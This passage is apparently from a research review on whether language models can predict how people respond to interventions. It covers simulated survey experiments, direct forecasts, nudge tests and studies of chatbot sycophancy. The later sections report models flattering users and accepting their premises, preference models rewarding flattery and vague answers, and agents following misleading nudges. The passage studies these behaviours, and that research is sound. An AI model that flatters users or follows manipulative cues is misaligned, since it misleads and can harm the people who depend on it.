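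If the human effect is 0.30 with the same standard error, the left side is 0.382 and the zero reference fails. A simulation that predicts 0.25, with a standard error of 0.02, is off by 0.05. The standard error of the difference is √(0.02² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.054, and 0.05 + 1.645 × 0.054 ≈ 0.14, so the simulation passes. Shao and colleagues use "separation" for this result, where the simulation passes and the zero reference fails. It is much better evidence that the simulated people respond to the intervention, but it isn't proof, because a noisy simulation with no real response can occasionally produce the same result by luck.

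The human experiment also limits how strict the test can be. With a standard error of 0.05, no independent simulation can pass at a margin below 1.645 × 0.05 ≈ 0.08, however accurate it is. A margin of 0.10 requires about 540 participants per group, and a margin of 0.20 requires about 136. Researchers can calculate these limits from the published human results before running any simulations.

Shao and colleagues applied the check to GPT-4's predictions for the 156 comparisons, with a margin of 0.20. GPT-4 passed 58 of them. An equally noisy simulation that didn't respond to the interventions would have passed about 61, so the number of passes is no evidence that GPT-4 predicts anything. The zero reference also passed 42 of the 58 but failed the other 16. An unresponsive simulation would have passed only 1.58 comparisons, on average, that the zero reference failed. GPT-4's simulated people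 therefore responded to the interventions in ways that resembled real people's responses.

Separation was possible on 84 comparisons, but GPT-4 achieved it on fewer than a fifth of them. Its exaggeration explains part of this shortfall, since it achieved separation on 22 after Shao and colleagues applied the correction factor. They chose the margin for this archive after the data were public and describe the analysis as exploratory. In every variant they tried, though, GPT-4 achieved separation far more often than an unresponsive simulation would have.

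The comparison with zero is also useful for other scores. GPT-4's results matched those of the human experiments on whether an effect was statistically significant in 91 or 110 of the 156 cases, depending on how the analysis handled noise in the simulation. Answering "not significant" every time would have been right in 93 cases.

### Claude Sonnet 5.5 and beliefs about other people

Shao and colleagues also ran a preregistered test of a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on two experiments about social norms. In one, 4,003 Americans either did or didn't learn that 79% of Americans think people should try to fight global warming. The other gave 3,361 people in 11 countries similar information about their own country. For each participant, Sonnet received the answers they gave before the intervention, then answered the remaining questions both with and without the new information.

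The information raised people's intentions to speak up about the climate by 0.007 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.031 in the second. Sonnet's predictions were close, at 0.028 and 0.040. With a margin of 0.10, Sonnet passed three of the four tests on intentions, but the zero reference passed all four. Qwen and Gemma also passed the test in the first experiment, even though they predicted that the information would slightly reduce intentions.

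Sonnet's predictions about people's beliefs were more revealing. Learning the true level of public support should raise people's estimates of it, especially if they had badly underestimated it. For each additional standard deviation by which people had underestimated support, the information raised their later estimates by an extra 0.182 standard deviations. For Sonnet's simulated people, the extra increase was 0.162. The zero reference, which predicts no effect, cannot reproduce this pattern, so the close match is good evidence that the simulated people used the information. But their estimates rose by only 0.065 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.351 in real people. Sonnet in effect assumed that people revise their beliefs about public support about a fifth as much as they do.

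The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Sonnet's simulated people started with the same misperceptions as the real ones, and the extra change per unit of misperception was nearly the same. The average change still differed by about 0.29 standard deviations, and most of that gap must be a shift that real people shared regardless of their earlier estimate. This shift may have occurred because the message also made participants more optimistic about norms it didn't mention. Shao and colleagues had registered the average change only as a descriptive outcome and chose to emphasize it after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

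A simulation can also underestimate an intervention's effect because its simulated people behave too well without the intervention. In another experiment, groups of five people had to pool 30 facts, and an AI facilitator increased the number of facts they mentioned by 2.9. When Sonnet played all five members, the groups without a facilitator already mentioned 27.2 facts on average. That left room for an increase of at most 2.8, and the simulated effect was 1.0.

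### Forecasts without simulated people

A model can also predict an experiment's effect directly from its plan. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested six recent models this way on preregistered economics studies, nearly all randomized, whose results came out after each model's training data ended. GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers released since May 2026. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported result.

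These forecasts also exaggerate effects much less than GPT-4's simulations. When forecasts from Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra were 0.10 higher, the reported effects were 0.086 to 0.090 higher on average. The correction factor above implies a difference of about 0.05 for GPT-4. The models' stated uncertainty was also realistic. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and the ranges from five of the six models contained it 75% to 83% of the time.

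Vivalt's comparison doesn't show whether the improvement came from better models, skipping the simulation or the different mix of studies. The studies also had unusually detailed plans, and the models tended to do better when the plan was longer. Only about a tenth of the 14,103 questions that Vivalt's procedure generated could be matched closely enough to a reported result.

It is also harder to infer what a model assumes about people from a good direct forecast. A model can learn from the research literature that economic interventions usually have small effects without having any expectation about how a particular person will react. GPT-6 Astra's forecasts were more accurate than predicting the average effect for every intervention, so it must have distinguished between interventions. But it may have done so by recalling how similar interventions performed in earlier trials. An assistant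 that uses this knowledge when it reads a research plan may not use it when it writes to a patient.

### When a forecast can replace an experiment

Hullman and colleagues make the most thorough case against substituting simulated people for real ones. They argue that most validation is "heuristic", meaning that researchers show that a model matches people in some experiments and then trust it in related ones. Even a very good match doesn't guarantee that the model will match people in the next experiment. Drawing on work by the economist Jens Ludwig and colleagues, they explain that a guarantee would require two conditions. The model must not have seen the relevant experiments in training, and replacing people's answers with the model's must not change the averages from which the researcher calculates the result.

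Small errors can violate the latter requirement. If a model overestimates donations by supporters of one party and underestimates those by supporters of the other, its average error may be zero while its estimate of the difference between the parties is wrong. Hullman and colleagues cite a computer simulation in which a model labeled 90% of cases correctly, but an analysis based on those labels was off by about 30%. Its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Researchers can rule out such errors only by collecting the human data that the model was meant to replace.

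They recommend combining the two sources instead. The simplest version estimates an average as

corrected average = model's average for a large group + (people's average − model's average for the people tested)

Suppose a model predicts that 40% of 100 randomly chosen patients will book an appointment after receiving a message, but only 30% do. If the model predicts 38% for 10,000 other patients, the corrected figure is 38 + (30 − 40) = 28%. The difference between two messages' corrected figures estimates the effect of sending one instead of the other. The correction removes the model's bias on average, however bad its predictions are.

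The gain in precision is modest so far. If the model's predictions correlate at r with people's answers, even an unlimited number of predictions makes the human sample at most as precise as one 1/(1 − r²) times its size. In one study that Hullman and colleagues describe, adding 100,000 simulated decisions made a sample of 10,000 people at most as precise as a sample of 11,275. By the formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34, and matching the precision of a sample twice as large would take a correlation of about 0.71. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) work out when several such methods improve precision and provide software for dividing a budget between real participants and predictions.

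The critique is convincing as an objection to claims that an effect exists or has a certain size. It has less force when the alternative to a forecast is a guess. A health office with money to test only three of thirty letters has to choose which three, and Vivalt argues that forecasts need only be better than the judgment people would otherwise rely on. Hullman and colleagues accept this exploratory use, but warn that it works worst where effects are small, as most are. In one set of simulations they cite, the model predicted the right direction for 10 of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones. The office could reasonably use a model to drop the least promising letters, but it would still need to run the trial.

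### Training on past experiments

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a particular kind of data, seems an obvious way to correct these errors. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 American survey experiments. They fine-tuned two small open models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40.

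Fine-tuning made the spread of simulated answers more realistic. Kolluri and colleagues measured the distance between the simulated and human distributions, where lower is better. For Qwen2.5-14B, the distance fell from 0.205 to 0.151, compared with 0.174 for GPT-4o. An even spread over all possible answers scored 0.203, so Qwen did no better than that before fine-tuning. Chance variation in the human data set a floor of about 0.125. But Qwen's accuracy on individual answers fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, showed the same trade-off. A model that reproduces the real variety of answers often mismatches answers and people.

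The largest improvement came when a model had been trained on other groups from the same experiment. The distance for Llama 3 8B then fell by 71%, from 0.219 to 0.063. A model could improve in this way without learning how interventions work, because most interventions change answers only slightly. If 40% of the control group and 42% of the treated group say yes, a model that has learned the first figure and repeats it for the treated group will match that group closely while predicting no effect. Kolluri and colleagues scored distributions and individual answers rather than treatment effects, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning improves predictions of effects.

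*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) tested whether fine-tuned models could reproduce treatment effects from two trials of incentives and nudges for vaccination, one in Sweden and one in Ghana. It concludes that simulated participants don't provide the size of the treatment effect. The Ghanaian trial is the cleaner test because the public training data for one of the models, OLMo 2, include the paper on the Swedish trial but not the one on the Ghanaian trial. Adding simulated participants to the Ghanaian trial brought no detectable benefit. The human results were too imprecise to show whether any single training method had reproduced the effect or only a weaker version of it.

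So far, fine-tuning has fixed the lack of variety in simulated answers, but nobody has shown that it fixes the errors in predicted effects. Multiplying the predictions by a correction factor takes less computation than fine-tuning and worked well for GPT-4 in survey experiments, but it requires known effects from similar experiments. A single factor also can't correct errors that go in different directions. GPT-4's predictions for survey experiments needed to be about half as large, while Sonnet's prediction for beliefs about other people's climate views needed to be more than five times as large.

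## Experiments that change one cue at a time

A forecast alone doesn't show which part of the text produced it. A model might forecast more bookings from a letter with a professor's endorsement because it expects people to trust professors, or because the endorsed letter is longer. A counterfactual test can distinguish these explanations. It compares the model's outputs for two inputs that differ in only one feature.

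A language model's answers vary by chance, so each version of the letter needs many runs. If a model predicts a booking in 62 of 100 runs with the endorsement and 50 of 100 without it, the estimated effect is 12 points, but the difference could easily be luck because its standard error is about 7 points. The same pair of letters can test the model's own susceptibility, by asking it to judge the claim, or its predictions about people, by asking it to forecast how patients will respond.

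### When one change brings others with it

In an experiment with people, raising the price of cola for one group changes nothing else about those people or the shop. In a simulation, the model fills in the shopper's past and surroundings, and it may assume a different shop when the price is higher. Gui and Toubia tested this in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) by having GPT-4o mini play a customer looking at one of 40 grocery products, at prices from zero to twice the normal price. When they asked what the customer had paid last time, the answer rose with the current price, and so did the model's estimate of a competitor's price.

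These hidden changes probably distorted the predictions. In a survey of about 1,000 Americans, people were less willing to buy a product as its price rose. As the price rose for simulated customers, they bought more at first and then less, even when the researchers left out the price of zero. Stating the missing facts created a new problem. With a competitor's price in the prompt, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor, whereas real shoppers often don't check the competitor's price.

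Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model that the price was drawn at random, so that the model has no reason to infer anything else from it. This reduced GPT-4o mini's average error in the probability of a purchase from 0.532 to 0.397, and it helped every other model they tried. Both errors are large, since always answering 50% can't be off by more than 0.5. The new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers, so some of the improvement may come from asking the model to predict a customer's choice instead of acting as the customer.

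*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) points out that human participants also fill gaps in a scenario with guesses that depend on the treatment. If real patients infer from a professor's name that a letter comes from a university, a model that infers the same thing is predicting them correctly. But the model makes a mistake if it also concludes that the patients who got this letter are better educated, because random assignment rules that out.

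Even a feature that the prompt leaves out can affect the result. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open models a question along with seven identical wrong answers from other participants. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the prompt didn't say who the others were, 17.4% when it called them AI assistants and 11.8% when it called them human. The rates for unlabeled and human participants don't differ reliably, and one explanation that Soffer and colleagues offer is that models already assume unlabeled participants are human.

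### When the model recognizes the experiment

A model given a famous experiment may repeat the published result, but it may also recognize what the researcher is looking for and supply it. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) introduces a benchmark called PsyAgentBench to separate these possibilities. In half of the trials, the prompt named the experiment, for instance by telling the model that it was a participant in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment. In the other half, it presented the same task as routine. Bose also ran each task in its textbook form and with invented content, replacing Asch's lines with strings of symbols to match and the disease problem with fictional logistics failures.

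The table shows the results for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The conformity figures are the share of answers that followed a unanimous wrong group. The framing figures are the difference between the share choosing the certain option when the text described gains and the share choosing it when the text described losses. Anchoring runs from 0, where an arbitrary number has no influence on an estimate, to 1, where the estimate follows it completely. A sunk cost effect means continuing a failing project because of money already spent.

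| | Unnamed, textbook | Unnamed, invented | Named, textbook | Named, invented | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 39.2% | about 37% |
| Framing | 2 points | 2 points | 62 points | 79 points | about 50 points |
| Anchoring | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 1.01 | about 0.49 |
| Sunk cost | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points | about 35 points |

Conformity and framing effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. Anchoring depended instead on the content of the question. The arbitrary number had no effect when the model could already answer the question, but the model copied the number when the quantity was invented. Copying may be reasonable in that case, since the number was the only information available.

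The invented content also helps detect contamination. Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2% of textbook trials when the prompt named the experiment and described the model as warm and cooperative. With invented content, the figure fell to 3.8%, as expected if the model was reproducing an experiment from its training data. The framing effect instead grew, from 62 points with textbook content to 79 with invented content, so recall of the published percentages can't explain it. The model may have learned more generally how framing experiments turn out. Bose used only one textbook scenario and one invented scenario, though, so the difference may come from those particular stories.

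A cue can also change whether the model answers. In an experiment on favoritism between arbitrary groups, gpt-oss-120B refused to divide points in 14.4% of unnamed textbook trials and 23.8% of named ones. Comparing the remaining answers then means comparing two samples that were filtered differently.

### A theory of people or compliance with a label

Naming an experiment in the prompt might reveal what a model has learned about how participants behave. It might also work as an instruction, because the model could take "conformity experiment" as a hint to conform. When gpt-oss-120B conformed, it sometimes stated the correct answer and then wrote that it was following the group. In those cases it wasn't simply confused about the lines, but either explanation could still be right. Its conformity rate of 83.3% was more than twice the human rate, so it wasn't reproducing people's behavior accurately.

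The framing result is better evidence of stored knowledge. A label that mentions framing doesn't indicate which option to favor, so to produce the human pattern the model must already encode what people tend to choose in each version. In the textbook scenario, it chose the certain option 99.4% of the time when outcomes were framed as gains and 37.5% when they were framed as losses. This 62-point gap is about twice the gap in the largest replication, so the model seems to have stored an exaggerated version of the textbook result.

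Neither explanation accounts for the sunk cost results. The effect is well known, but naming it made no difference, perhaps partly because the scenario explicitly said that abandoning the project was more cost-effective.

Bose proposes mislabeling the task in the prompt, a test the study didn't run. If a model still conforms in Asch's task when the prompt calls the task a study of anchoring, the model has recognized the task itself; if it stops conforming, it was responding to the label. A simpler addition would be to ask the model what share of participants would give the wrong answer. If a model conforms in 83% of trials but predicts that 35% of participants would, its expectation about people is accurate even though its role-play doesn't reflect it.

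The 41,904 trials are limited evidence because they are repeated calls to a few models, spread over seven experiments, two of which Bose set aside because they didn't carry over to language models. The study has a single author, who ran only the Asch task on more than one model. Without an added personality description, the two Llama models conformed in fewer than 1% of trials whether or not the prompt named the experiment, so the effect of naming it may be specific to gpt-oss-120B.

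The 0% in unnamed trials also depends on how obvious the right answer is. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, gave six recent models sentences with a missing word, such as "the ___ destruction of the rainforest". Each model first filled in the blank 100 times on its own. It then chose between two words after reading that other participants had all picked the one it had used less often. With ten other participants, the models chose the group's word 49 percentage points more often on average if they had often used it themselves, 30 points more if it was an unused word close in meaning to their usual one, and no more often if its meaning was very different. These models follow a group without being told the name of the experiment, but only toward answers that are already plausible, whereas Asch's participants followed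 the group even when it was plainly wrong.

### Models' own responses to nudges

Like studies of conformity in models, a growing body of work on nudges measures susceptibility. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, had eight models play a game in which the player picks one of several baskets of hidden prizes and can pay to look inside. People picked a particular basket 51% of the time when nothing marked it and 88% when it was the default. Without a default, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini behaved much like people, but they took the default nearly 100% of the time when there was one. An early suggestion of a random basket persuaded people 37% of the time and the models between 62% and 99%.

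Following a nudge can help. The default was the basket with the most prizes, and taking it raised GPT-4o mini's average earnings from 143 to 180 points, compared with an increase from 161 to 175 for people. But the models also followed cues that pointed to worse options. The published version of the study, *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026), reports that newer reasoning models sometimes respond about as strongly as people do, though inconsistently and only with a lot of computation. *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the study covered 14 models. When the game made unhelpful information cheaper to reveal, people followed the nudge 57% of the time, and most of the models followed it 83% to 100% of the time.

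*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) found that more reasoning made computer-using agents less susceptible to defaults but more susceptible to information about what others choose. *Nudging Decision Models* (2026) tested models built to decide quickly, without written reasoning. Three of them chose the target product 97.5% to 99.9% of the time when it was the default, and 75% to 96% of the time when the cue was social influence.

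The pull of a default also depends on how the prompt words it. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, tested seven models on two games for four players. In one, each player decides how much to take from a shared resource, and in the other, how much to contribute to a common fund. The prompt filled in a number in advance, and the researchers read the model's probability for that number directly from its output:

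pull = P(number | default shown) − P(number | no default)

| How the prompt described the default | Average pull, taking | Average pull, contributing |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected, but the player can change it | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Pre-filled, and the player may keep it or choose another | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Shown by default, and the player should select any number they prefer | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Suggested by the system | 0.70 | 0.32 |

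Individual models changed much more than these averages. With a default of 18 in the taking game, Llama 3.3's probability of choosing 18 was 0.99 under the first wording and 0.00 under the third. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) likewise found that the exact text of a nudge affects how agents shop online. A single test with one wording is therefore weak evidence of a model's general susceptibility.

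None of these results shows what a model expects of people. An agent that accepts every default may still correctly forecast that 88% of people will accept a particular one. It may also accept defaults for reasons that don't apply to people, such as having been trained to treat text in a prompt as an instruction. Montero-Porras and colleagues make no claim about the cause. To measure expectations, a researcher has to ask the model to forecast how many people will keep a default, or to choose the default that will raise the most money.

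### Predicting biased decisions in a conversation

GPT-4o's own choices between gambles resembled its predictions of people's choices, but models' choices and predictions don't always match. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) compared models with 1,648 people who had made a choice while talking to a chatbot. Three of the six choice problems tested framing, and the other three tested status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. Before the choice, the chatbot either asked people simple questions about topics such as music or had them compare several artists' pay and ratings and memorize the details.

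On an investment problem with two options, GPT-4.1's answer matched the person's choice 28% of the time when the prompt contained only the problem. The figure rose to 62% when the prompt also told the model that it was a study participant and gave the person's age, sex, employment and similar facts, and to 76% when the earlier conversation was added. On a choice between driving and public transit, the three figures were 34%, 47% and 63%. The conversation made little difference on the other four problems, and for a choice of restaurant the model's answer never matched more than half the time.

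When Pilli and Nallur replaced people's replies with random text, the model's accuracy barely changed. The model must have relied mainly on something else in the transcript, such as the chatbot's own questions, so its better predictions don't show that it learned about the individual from the conversation.

The researchers also used Cohen's h to compare the size of each bias in people and in GPT-4.1's predictions. This measure is 0 if the wording makes no difference and about 3.14 if it switches everyone from one option to the other. The table gives the results for the most neutral prompt.

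| Problem | People, easy conversation | People, demanding conversation | GPT-4.1, easy | GPT-4.1, demanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease problem | 0.21 | 0.73 | 1.77 | 2.45 |
| Distance to a restaurant in miles or minutes | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| Environmental message about transit | 0.23 | 0.57 | 2.22 | 1.98 |
| Budget allocation, status quo | 0.78 | 0.79 | 1.50 | 0.89 |
| Investment, status quo | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
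| College job offer, status quo | 0.46 | 0.58 | 2.78 | 2.77 |

In the problem about a job offer after a demanding conversation, people's value of 0.58 corresponds to a difference of at most 28 percentage points, while the model's 2.77 corresponds to about 97 points. In effect, the model predicted that nearly everyone would stay in whichever job the problem described as their current one.

Some of this exaggeration probably comes from the method. Pilli and Nallur set the models to give their most likely answer every time. A model that estimated that 60% of people would stay in one version and 40% in the other would predict "stay" for everyone in the first and for nobody in the second. Asking the model for a percentage, or reading its probabilities, would show how large an effect it predicts.

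GPT-4.1 was better at predicting whether a bias would appear. Across the six problems, each with two kinds of conversation, it was right in 9 of 12 cases. In the other three, it showed a bias that people didn't reliably show. GPT-5 was right in 4 cases. Telling GPT-4.1 to be highly susceptible to cognitive biases reduced its score to 7, because it then showed a bias in almost every case.

According to the abstract, the models also reproduced how a demanding conversation strengthens biases, but the evidence for this is weak. In people, the effect grew for both the disease problem and the transit message. With the neutral prompt, GPT-4.1's predicted effect grew for the disease problem but shrank for the transit message. The closest match came from the prompt that demanded bias, and with only six problems, that match could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The prompts also told the models to act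 as participants, so the study mixes prediction with role-play. Several of the problems are classics that were probably discussed in the models' training data.

### Models that predict what raters prefer

Many developers train chatbots with a preference model, which scores answers as a stand-in for human raters. Its job is to predict a human reaction, so a wrong score is a wrong assumption about people. If two answers have scores s₁ and s₂, the usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers the first is

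P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂)))

With scores of 2 and 1, this gives 73%.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested what these scores depend on by building pairs of answers that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. A language model asked to add jargon to an answer may also fix a clumsy phrase, so the researchers had it rewrite the jargon-filled answer back into plain language and compared the two rewritten versions. Any polish from rewriting should then be in both. Other differences can remain, as in the paper's illustration of flattery, where the plain answer mentions research and the flattering one doesn't.

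For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four preference models. The models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs for vagueness and jargon, usually because they chose the vague or technical answer more often than people did. They disagreed on about 41% of pairs for flattery and about 13% for lists, which people also liked. The disagreement rate for length was between the rate for lists and the rates for vagueness and jargon.

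The flattery result shows why comparing overall rates isn't enough. People preferred the flattering answer about half the time, and the preference models did so at a similar rate, but the models were poor at predicting when people would prefer it. They disagreed with people on 41% of pairs, only slightly better than the 50% expected from a coin toss.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested general-purpose chatbots as judges. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time. These results are harder to interpret, because a chatbot choosing between answers may be giving its own opinion instead of predicting a rater's.

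The errors probably started in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training examples, when only one of two answers contained a list, raters chose the one with the list 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose that one 54.4% of the time. A preference model can turn such a slight tendency into a general rule. In the test pairs, the features had an average correlation of 0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's.

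The proposed repair adds training examples made from pairs in which neither answer had the feature. The researchers rewrote the rejected answer to include the feature and kept it marked as rejected. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of preference models hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose by about 4 points for flattery and 5 for lists. With 100 pairs per feature, increases this small could be noise, but real increases would be plausible because the new examples only show the feature in rejected answers. They can teach the model that people dislike lists without showing it when people find lists useful.

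### A test for authority and pressure

No experiment in this section varies an authority cue or social pressure and collects predictions of how people will respond. Pilli and Nallur come closest in method, but they studied framing and the status quo. Shao and colleagues' test of information about other people's climate views comes closest in subject, although learning what most people think is a milder influence than group pressure.

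A health office could test the effect of medical authority by randomly sending patients one of three vaccination letters: a plain letter, one with an immunology professor's endorsement, and one with an equally long endorsement from someone without medical expertise. Comparing the last two would separate the effect of authority from the effect of adding any endorsement. Using several professors and wordings would keep the result from depending on one person or sentence. To test social pressure, the office could add a letter that truthfully states how many neighbors have already booked.

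Before the results are in, the researcher would ask the model what percentage of patients will book after each letter. The researcher should tell the model that the office assigned the letters at random, as Gui and Toubia recommend. The researcher shouldn't mention Milgram or call the trial a study of authority, since Bose found that a label can produce the textbook effect by itself. In separate conversations, the researcher would test whether the professor's name influences the model itself, and which letter the model chooses when the goal is to get as many bookings as possible.

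The trial would have to be large. If 30% of patients book after the layperson's letter and 34% after the professor's, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance requires

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.34 × 0.66) / 0.04² ≈ 2,130 patients per letter

Suppose the trial finds this 4-point difference. A model that forecast 12 points overestimates how much authority influences patients. A model that forecast the same increase for both endorsements predicts that any name helps, whatever the person's expertise. If the model forecast 4 points but chose the plain letter, its forecasts are a poor guide to how it will treat patients.

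## Asking a model what it assumes about the user

The simplest way to find out what a chatbot assumes about a user is to ask it. The assumptions it states in reply are called verbalized assumptions. Asking takes a single prompt, works on models whose activations are private, and can turn up assumptions a researcher wouldn't have thought to test. But the answer is useful only if it is related to how the model treats the user, which is hard to establish. Cheng and colleagues studied this in detail with models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B.

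### Two ways of asking

The open-ended prompt asks the model to list its three most likely "mental models" of the user, each with a name, a description and a probability, before replying to the user's message. The structured prompts ask it to score nine assumptions about the user from 0 to 1 and explain each score before replying. Five of the nine come from a psychological classification of the kinds of support people seek, and Cheng and colleagues added four that they expected to affect sycophancy.

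One user wrote that they were struggling to make sense of their boyfriend deleting all his photos of them. GPT-4o gave three possible mental models of the user. The most likely, with a probability of 0.5, was that the user distrusted the boyfriend. The other two were that the user was anxious and overthinking, and that the user was looking for a rational explanation, such as accidental deletion. The table gives GPT-4o's structured scores for the same message.

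| Assumption about the user | GPT-4o's score | Expected effect on sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks emotional support | 0.85 | more |
| Seeks validation | 0.80 | more |
| Knows more about the situation than the model | 0.70 | more |
| Is in the right | 0.60 | more |
| Seeks to belong to a group | 0.40 | more |
| Seeks company | 0.20 | more |
| Seeks information and guidance | 0.70 | less |
| Seeks objectivity | 0.50 | less |
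| Seeks practical help | 0.10 | less |

### What the models answered

Cheng and colleagues used six collections of messages, three of which contained requests for personal advice, including r/AmITheAsshole posts whose authors were in the wrong. In the open-ended answers for these three, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase, appearing in 12% to 16% of responses. It appeared in over a quarter of GPT-4o's and Gemini's responses to the r/AmITheAsshole posts. The word "validation" appeared in about 26% of the assumptions about people asking for advice, compared with 2% for a sample of ordinary chatbot conversations.

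The structured scores are more mixed. Posts from r/AmITheAsshole averaged 0.73 for seeking validation and 0.76 for seeking information and guidance. General advice questions averaged 0.62 for validation and 0.83 for information and guidance. The models rated both groups of users as wanting advice at least as much as validation. Both groups differed from people asking trivia questions in their high validation scores, as the trivia questions averaged only 0.16 for validation.

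People who read the same messages found the assumptions plausible. For 90 messages, each model listed ten mental models in order of probability, and human raters picked the best of the first, fifth and tenth. They picked the first more than 40% of the time for every model, compared with 33% by chance, but the difference was significant only for GPT-4o and Gemini. On a five-point accuracy scale, the raters' picks averaged 4.3 for GPT-4o and 3.7 for Gemini and Llama 3.3 70B. These averages are biased upward because raters scored only the description they had judged best.

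For the structured scores, the researchers calculated how often a model ranks two messages in the same order as human annotators do, a measure called AUC. Guessing gives 0.5. The three largest models averaged about 0.72, with about 0.9 for emotional support and 0.60 to 0.69 for seeking objectivity. As in the experiment with colored candy, the score measures only agreement with other observers, who didn't know the people who wrote the messages.

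The researchers also gave the models eight transcripts from six people who had suffered severe psychological harm during long, delusional conversations with chatbots. Each transcript had more than 500 turns. In all three large models, the assumptions expected to increase sycophancy scored higher than the others. Those scores also rose during the conversations for GPT-4o and Gemini. For Llama 3.3 70B, both groups of scores fell, possibly because it handles long texts less well.

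The rising scores may have been accurate, because someone who confides in a chatbot for hundreds of turns may well come to want its company. So the transcripts don't show that a false assumption caused the delusions. In 180 shorter, simulated conversations, the scores for seeking emotional support, company and belonging rose in all three models. The score for seeking validation fell in two models and showed no clear trend in the third, GPT-4o.

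### From stated assumptions to sycophantic replies

To measure sycophancy, Cheng and colleagues had a language model grade each reply from 1 to 5 on emotional validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's premise, and they checked these grades against human judgments. Replies were more validating when the model had stated that the user sought emotional support (a correlation of 0.62), and more accepting of the premise when it had stated that the user was right (0.47). These correlations are across different messages, so differences between the messages could explain them. A distressed message can lead to both a high score for emotional support and a warm reply, even if the score doesn't influence the reply.

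Asking a model for its assumptions also changed its replies, sometimes making them more sycophantic. The model writes its reply after its assumptions, so it can build on them.

Cheng and colleagues next tested whether the assumptions could be read from a model's activations while it processed the message. They trained 63 linear probes to predict the stated scores from the activations of Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. On average, the probes explained 64% of the variation in scores for the larger model and 50% for the smaller one. They explained 91% of the variation in the larger model's scores for emotional support.

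But the probes predicted other models' scores nearly as well. On the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, the AUC was 0.85 for that model's own scores, 0.82 for GPT-4o's and 0.81 for Gemini's. On the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, the probes did worst with the model's own scores, at 0.72, and best with those of Llama 3.3 70B, at 0.81. The probes may therefore detect features of a message that would lead any capable reader to think its author wants comfort, rather than an assumption particular to the model.

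In a counterfactual test, the researchers compared each probe's scores on 300 messages when they added a sentence such as "Assume the user is seeking emotional support" and when they added its negation. The scores differed in the expected direction for all but two probes. Because the two sentences share almost all their words, the mention of emotional support alone doesn't explain the difference. The test shows that the activations reflect an explicit instruction about the user, but not that the model forms the same assumption without one.

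### Steering the assumptions

Steering provides better evidence because it tests whether changing an assumption changes the replies. Cheng and colleagues added each probe's direction to the activations at several positive and negative strengths. In general, strengthening the assumptions expected to increase sycophancy made replies more validating and more indirect. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information or practical help made replies less validating and slightly less accepting of the user's premise.

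All seven probes for emotional support steadily increased validation. But only three of the seven probes for the assumption that the user is right significantly increased acceptance of the user's premise, even though the stated version of this assumption had correlated with that acceptance.

Cheng and colleagues expected a model to be less sycophantic if it assumed that the user wanted objectivity, but steering toward this assumption made replies more indirect with six of the seven probes. They suggest that steering away from it makes replies more opinionated and therefore more direct. A model might also treat objectivity as balance, and so list points on both sides without telling a user who was in the wrong. The researchers left this assumption out when they calculated the combined effects of those expected to reduce sycophancy, so the combined results are weaker evidence for the original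 hypothesis than they appear.

Steering had little effect on factual questions. When users suggested a wrong answer to a trivia question, steering with most of the probes didn't significantly change how much the suggestion reduced the model's accuracy. Steering toward objectivity-seeking made the drop larger. On cancer questions with a false premise, only steering the assumptions about objectivity and about who knew more had significant effects, and these were small. As Cheng and colleagues point out, changing what a model assumes about a user can't give it medical knowledge it lacks. Their evidence for steering is much stronger on the tone of personal advice than on agreement with false claims.

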